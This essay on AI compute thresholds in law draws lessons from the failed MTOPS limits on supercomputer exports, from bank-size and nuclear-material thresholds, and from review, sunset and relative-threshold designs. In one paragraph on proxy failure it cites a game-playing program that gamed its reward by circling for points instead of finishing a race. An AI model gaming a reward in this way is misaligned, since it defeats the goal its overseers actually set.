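| January 2002 | 190,000 MTOPS | All buyers in Tier 3 |
| April 2006 | 0.75 weighted teraflops | New metric |

The limit rose almost a thousandfold in ten years, doubling about once a year. By 2004 ordinary new desktop computers scored between 6,000 and 12,000 MTOPS, so many of them would have needed a licence for export to Russia under the 1996 rule.

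Officials kept raising the limit because they did not think they could control computers that manufacturers sold in huge numbers. The Bureau of Export Administration (2000), the Commerce office then in charge, attributed one increase to continuing advances in the computer industry. According to GAO, officials set the 28,000-MTOPS limit after asking manufacturers what they would be selling within about six months. They learned that a 26,000-MTOPS computer with eight processors would be widely available in early 2001, and set the limit slightly above it. The 2002 limit of 190,000 MTOPS matched the performance of a popular server with 32 of Intel's new Itanium chips.

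This method says nothing about what a foreign army could do with 28,000 MTOPS. Two studies had tried to supply that information. In 1995 Seymour Goodman, Peter Wolcott and Grey Burkhart at Stanford University, working for the Commerce and Defense departments, proposed setting the limit between two bounds. In simplified form, a limit T makes sense only if

U ≤ T < M

where U is the performance of the best computer that the government cannot keep out of foreign hands, and M is the lowest performance that an important military use requires. If U overtakes M, no limit can protect that use. The authors already thought MTOPS a poor benchmark, because computers were spreading and changing so quickly.

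In a second study in 1998, Goodman, Wolcott and Patrick Homer found 172 military applications that had run on computers of up to 28,000 MTOPS, 47 of them on machines between 20,000 and 28,000. They warned that these figures were rough indications, since a problem solved on a large machine might also run on a smaller one. They also asked the government which countries could put such computers to military use, and got few answers.

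In 1997 Congress passed a law requiring the president to justify each increase in the Tier 3 threshold, but the requirement had little effect on how the government chose the number. The president had to report on whether other countries could supply similar computers, on all potential military uses at the new level, and on how those uses would affect national security. GAO found that the August 2000 report mentioned only 22 of the 172 uses and did not assess the security effect of any of them. Defense Department officials said they had lacked the resources for a study of their own.

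### Why the metric failed

Buyers could also get around the limit by linking many small computers together. By 1999, clusters built from ordinary parts had ratings of up to about 70,000 MTOPS, two and a half times the limit that the president set the following year. Linking the machines added only 10 to 30 per cent to their cost. In the Stanford formula, U had passed 28,000 and therefore exceeded the level needed for all 172 military uses on the list, except those that clusters handled badly. These included problems that could not be split into parts and battlefield calculations that needed an immediate answer.

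The MTOPS metric was also flawed because it depended heavily on a chip's clock speed and ignored how fast data moved between the processor and memory. Experts who met in December 1997 found that a machine's real performance could differ from its rating by a factor of two. Chipmakers then added circuits for sound and video that did many short operations at once, which raised a chip's MTOPS score without making it much better at simulating a warhead.

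GAO, the Defense Science Board and the think tank CSIS all recommended dropping MTOPS in 2000 and 2001. In January 2001 President Clinton went further and supported ending the export controls on computers because there was no meaningful standard, but the 1997 law required him to keep them. In May 2003 the House of Representatives voted 217 to 207 against repealing those requirements. Supporters of the metric argued that it gave everyone a common measure and that an imperfect benchmark was better than none.

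The replacement came in 2006, after the Defense and Energy departments had tested which computers mattered for their own weapons work. "Adjusted peak performance" counts only operations on numbers of 64 bits or more:

APP = w₁r₁ + w₂r₂ + … + wₙrₙ

Each r is a processor's speed in trillions of floating-point operations per second, and each w is a weight. Vector processors, which apply one instruction to a whole list of numbers and were common in specialised supercomputers, have a weight of 0.9, and other processors have a weight of 0.3. A computer made of ordinary processors therefore reached the limit of 0.75 at 2.5 trillion operations per second, and a vector machine at about 0.83 trillion. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Implementation of New Formula for Calculating Computer Performance* (2006) explains that the weights reflected the performance of real machines and focused the controls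 on the specialised systems that mattered most to national security. When regulators set the limit, they also took account of the Chinese clusters that already ranked among the world's 500 fastest computers. They have since raised this limit too.

Officials sometimes forgot to update the less prominent thresholds. One provision exempted computers of up to 500 MTOPS from an extra review. It became redundant in 1998, when the general control level rose from 260 to 2,000, but remained in the regulations until the 2006 revision. Another limit, for countries that the United States accused of supporting terrorism, was still 6 MTOPS in 2006, roughly the speed of Intel's 386 chip from 1985. Even the general level was updated late. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *High Performance Computer Update* (2003) records its rise from 28,000 to 190,000 in December 2003, almost two years after the Tier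 3 limit had reached that figure.

### Speed, totals and borders

The export limit measured how fast a machine could work, while a compute threshold counts all the operations in a training run. A computer at the 2002 limit of 1.9 × 10^11 operations a second would need about 17 million years to perform 10^26 operations.

Because a compute threshold counts total operations, it also avoids the weakness that ruined MTOPS. A buyer could stay under the MTOPS limit on each machine by linking several machines, but a developer that spreads a training run over ten data centres must still add up all the operations. Better training methods and distillation are the closer equivalent of linking machines, because they let a developer reach the same result while staying below the threshold.

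The export rule is a weaker precedent for regulating domestic companies. It covered sales to foreigners, over which Congress and the president have especially wide powers, and American companies could still build and use computers of any speed at home. It therefore does not show that the government may supervise domestic training. Executive Order 14110 combined elements of both kinds of rule. Besides setting a threshold for training runs, it used a speed threshold like the export rule's, requiring owners of domestic computing clusters to report any that could perform 10^20 operations a second.

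Export licences and reporting duties also have different purposes. An export licence can keep a machine from a hostile buyer, so it is pointless once the buyer can get equal computing power elsewhere. A reporting duty is meant to inform the government, which is useful even if other countries have similar models. The Stanford condition therefore matters much more for a cap on training than for a reporting duty. A cap would fail in the same way as the limit of 28,000 if a foreign laboratory could train a dangerous model with less compute than the cap allows, or in a place that inspectors cannot reach.

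### Bank assets and plutonium

Thresholds based on size are common in domestic law. After the 2008 financial crisis, the Dodd-Frank Act of 2010 required stricter supervision of banks with at least $50 billion in assets. They had to undergo stress tests, hold more liquid assets and write plans for their own orderly failure. Critics said the threshold covered regional banks whose collapse would not endanger the economy, and Barney Frank, one of the law's two main sponsors, later agreed that it was too low. In 2018 Congress raised it to $250 billion but let the Federal Reserve apply stricter rules to banks with more than $100 billion.

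Silicon Valley Bank had about $209 billion in assets at the end of 2022. It failed in March 2023, after customers tried to withdraw $42 billion in a day. In its review, the Federal Reserve primarily blamed the bank's managers, but also found that weaker requirements and less assertive supervision after 2018 had contributed. It estimated that under the earlier rules the bank would have been about 9 per cent short of the liquid assets it needed in December 2022. The higher threshold was not solely responsible, since the Federal Reserve could have been stricter but chose not to be.

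Defenders of compute thresholds can cite the bank rule as proof that a legislature may supervise domestic companies by size, without showing that each one is dangerous, and may set the threshold at a round number. The rule offers less support for using compute as the measure, because Congress had just seen large banks fail, and a bank's assets are part of what its failure puts at risk.

Nuclear regulation offers a threshold for a catastrophe that, as far as anyone knows, has never happened: the theft of enough material for a bomb. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission requires its strictest physical protection, including armed guards, for any site with at least 5,000 grams of weapons-usable material by this formula:

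grams = uranium-235 + 2.5 × (uranium-233 + plutonium)

Uranium-235 counts only if the uranium containing it is enriched to 20 per cent or more. A site with 3 kilograms of such uranium-235 and 1 kilogram of plutonium has a weighted total of 5,500 grams, which exceeds the threshold. The formula is a weighted sum, like adjusted peak performance, but it has lasted for decades because the physics of a chain reaction does not change as computer design does.

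The nuclear example is good evidence that governments can set a threshold without waiting for a disaster. But regulators knew from weapons tests and two bombed cities roughly how much material a bomb takes, and nobody knows how much training compute a dangerous AI model takes. Plutonium is also hard to make and, unlike a trained model, impossible to copy. Even with plutonium, more skilled designers need less material. Thomas Cochran and Christopher Paine of the Natural Resources Defense Council argued in 1995 that an expert designer could get a one-kiloton explosion from about 1 kilogram, while international inspectors treat 8 kilograms as the significant amount.

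### How a proxy fails

*The Governance Misspecification Problem*, an article from the Institute for Law and AI, gives a general account of these failures. It uses the term "governance misspecification" for cases where a legal rule relies unsuccessfully on a proxy. The term comes from AI research. In 2016, researchers at OpenAI trained a program to play a boat-racing game and rewarded it for points instead of for winning. The program drove in circles, collecting bonuses and crashing into other boats, and never finished the race. Legislators can make the same mistake by basing a rule on something easy to measure instead of what they want.

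A rule may be overinclusive, covering harmless cases, or underinclusive, missing harmful ones. In 2011 Nevada passed the first American law on driverless cars, but its definition of them was so broad that it included new cars with automatic collision avoidance. The legislature had to repeal the law and start again. The Audio Home Recording Act of 1992 was underinclusive and became obsolete in less than six years. Congress wanted to charge royalties on digital copying equipment and expected people to buy digital tape recorders. The Act excluded recordings stored on computer hard drives, and when portable MP3 players appeared, a court held that it did not cover them.

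Technical change can also make a rule overinclusive and underinclusive at once. According to the article, this will probably happen to compute thresholds as chips get cheaper and training methods improve. The cost of training a basic image classifier to 93 per cent accuracy, for example, fell from $1,000 to $5 between 2017 and 2021.

MTOPS is the article's main warning about metrics. According to the article, the limit worked at first, but for nearly seven years before 2006 it had no significant relation to its purpose. Officials raised the Tier 3 limit at every revision because they were trying to keep up with a market. Legislators now setting AI thresholds, by contrast, have reason to raise the number as training runs grow and to lower it as efficiency improves, so a regulator cannot simply follow a trend.

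The analysis suggests four remedies: avoid proxies where possible, state the rule's purpose in its text, review the rule regularly, and update it quickly. A purpose clause helps when a word is vague. If a park bans "vehicles" to keep the air clean, a judge can allow an electric wheelchair. Such a clause would do little for a compute threshold, because 9 × 10^25 is below 10^26 whatever the rule's purpose. In the MP3 case, the court acknowledged that its reading would make the Act largely ineffective, but still followed the plain words. Exact thresholds therefore depend more on review and updating than vague standards do.

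### Reviews and expiry dates

California's SB 53 requires the state's Department of Technology to advise the legislature every year, starting by 1 January 2027, on any changes to the definitions that decide which models and developers the law covers. *Report Section 22757.14 of the Business and Professions Code*, an entry in the state's official list of reports, shows a report due every January with no end date. The department must consider federal and international thresholds and the views of industry, academics and others. According to the California Department of Technology's *Transparency in Frontier AI Act*, it must also consider whether developers can tell before training if the law will cover them, how simple the test is, and whether outsiders can verify the answer. Training compute does well on the first two of these practical criteria, so some form of compute threshold is likely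 to remain after the review, even if the number changes.

The department stopped accepting public comments at the end of May 2026, six months before Anthropic disclosed that most of its models that year had stayed below 10^26 FLOP. The department can still consider the disclosure, but only the legislature can act on the department's advice. In *California’s AI law works by staying narrow*, the think tank Reason Foundation praises the law's limited scope and predicts that it will need updating "time and time again", because efficiency often doubles every 16 months.

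Illinois has a slower schedule, with its first annual recommendations due in 2029. If efficiency doubles every year, a capability that takes 10^26 FLOP at the start of 2027 will take a quarter as much compute by the start of 2029. New York has created an office in its Department of Financial Services to oversee large developers and report annually. In the EU, the Commission itself can change the threshold.

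A sunset clause goes further than a review, because the rule ends on a set date unless the legislature renews it. Passing any law is difficult, so an old number in a permanent statute tends to stay in force, while a rule with a sunset clause may lapse entirely. The federal ban on certain semiautomatic rifles expired in 2004, ten years after it passed, and Congress has not renewed it.

A sunset clause may also fail to end the rules it covers, as happened with the supercomputer controls. Their legal basis, the Export Administration Act of 1979, lapsed in August 2001. The president kept the regulations in force under the International Emergency Economic Powers Act, the statute later at issue in the tariff case, until Congress passed a replacement in 2018. For a compute threshold, an expiry date on the number alone would be safer than one on the whole law, provided the statute specified what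 would apply once the number expired.

Brundage and colleagues suggest that each safety audit state its assumptions and lapse automatically when one of them stops being true. A legislature could similarly require a new decision on a threshold once, for example, a model below it matched the best models above it on an agreed set of tests, though someone would still have to run those tests.

### Lines that move with the leaders

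A relative threshold avoids revision by covering systems according to how they compare with the best ones. GAO described two early versions in 2000. Under one, an exporter would need a licence for any computer fast enough to join the list of the world's 500 fastest, which researchers update twice a year using a public test. Under the other, from Sandia National Laboratories, officials would check every six months which chips had entered mass production and set the limit at a multiple of one chip's performance. Supporters liked that such limits would keep pace with the technology. A government official objected that a limit based on sales had no connection with national security.

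That objection applies to AI too. A model that could help an amateur make a virus does not become safe because a rival releases a better one. If a threshold covered only the ten best models, or those within a year of the leaders, dangerous models would drop out of coverage as the field advanced. A relative threshold suits early warning, but it is a poor basis for duties that should last as long as the danger does, such as guarding a model against theft.

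It also creates the uncertainty that California's criteria try to avoid, though a regulator could reduce this by publishing a number once a year. For example, it could set the threshold at one-fifth of the compute used in the largest known training run. If that run used 5 × 10^26 FLOP, the next year's threshold would be 10^26 FLOP, and every developer would know it in advance. But this threshold would follow only the growth in compute, so it would rise even in a year when more efficient training gave reason to lower it.

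### Who should change the number

Easy revision has drawbacks. Dickinson rejects the common view that fast technological change calls for equally fast lawmaking, and the export controls partly support him. The government announced four new limits between July 1999 and January 2001. In 2001 it promised to review them every six months while looking for a different metric to avoid what the official report chapter *High Performance Computers* (2001) called "continuous review cycles".

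More recently, in October 2022, the Commerce Department restricted exports of advanced AI chips to China, and Nvidia designed slightly weaker versions that complied. A year later the department banned exports of those too, with less than a week's notice. Commerce Secretary Gina Raimondo warned that if companies redesigned a chip to get around a threshold, "I'm going to control it the very next day". Revising the rules this quickly closes loopholes, but companies cannot plan for the changes.

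Critics also object that an agency that decides whom a law covers is in effect writing the law. This objection seems to have persuaded California's legislators. Under the vetoed SB 1047, a state agency would have redefined "covered model" every year by regulation, with the approval of a new board. The first versions of SB 53 gave a similar power to the Attorney General. According to the July 2025 analysis by the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection (2025), if the Attorney General thought that poorer developers, or those well behind the leaders, also posed a catastrophic risk, only the legislature could add them. By September, the annual recommendations had replaced the Attorney General's power. The committee listed the power's removal among several changes meant to satisfy opponents.

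California has thus kept lawmaking with elected officials, but it has also accepted the kind of inertia that kept MTOPS in use until 2006. The objection about predictability is easier to answer, because advance notice can solve most of the problem. A law could apply the threshold in force on the day a training run begins, so that a later change would not affect a run already under way. Notice matters more for AI than it did for exports, because every increase in the Tier 3 limit freed companies from a burden, while lowering a compute threshold to 10^25 would impose new duties.

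Delegation is a harder problem, but a legislature could give an agency limited power to change the threshold. The agency could move it within a fixed range, for instance from 10^25 to 10^27, if it gave reasons and six months' notice. The legislature would still make the main decision, and courts would strictly enforce the range. Under the FRONTIER Act, an official may raise the threshold but not lower it. That rule would have suited supercomputers, but it suits AI less well because the latest evidence about efficiency points towards a lower threshold.

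By the end, no range of MTOPS values would have worked, because the unit itself was wrong. *Escaping AI's Measurement Trap*, in Issues in Science and Technology, argues that measures degrade once people have a reason to optimise against them, so oversight must include ways to detect when those measures stop working. The experts who met in 1997 had said much the same about export controls, and recommended re-evaluating any control measure every two years. California's review allows for a change of measure, because the department may propose a different definition of a frontier model as well as a different threshold.
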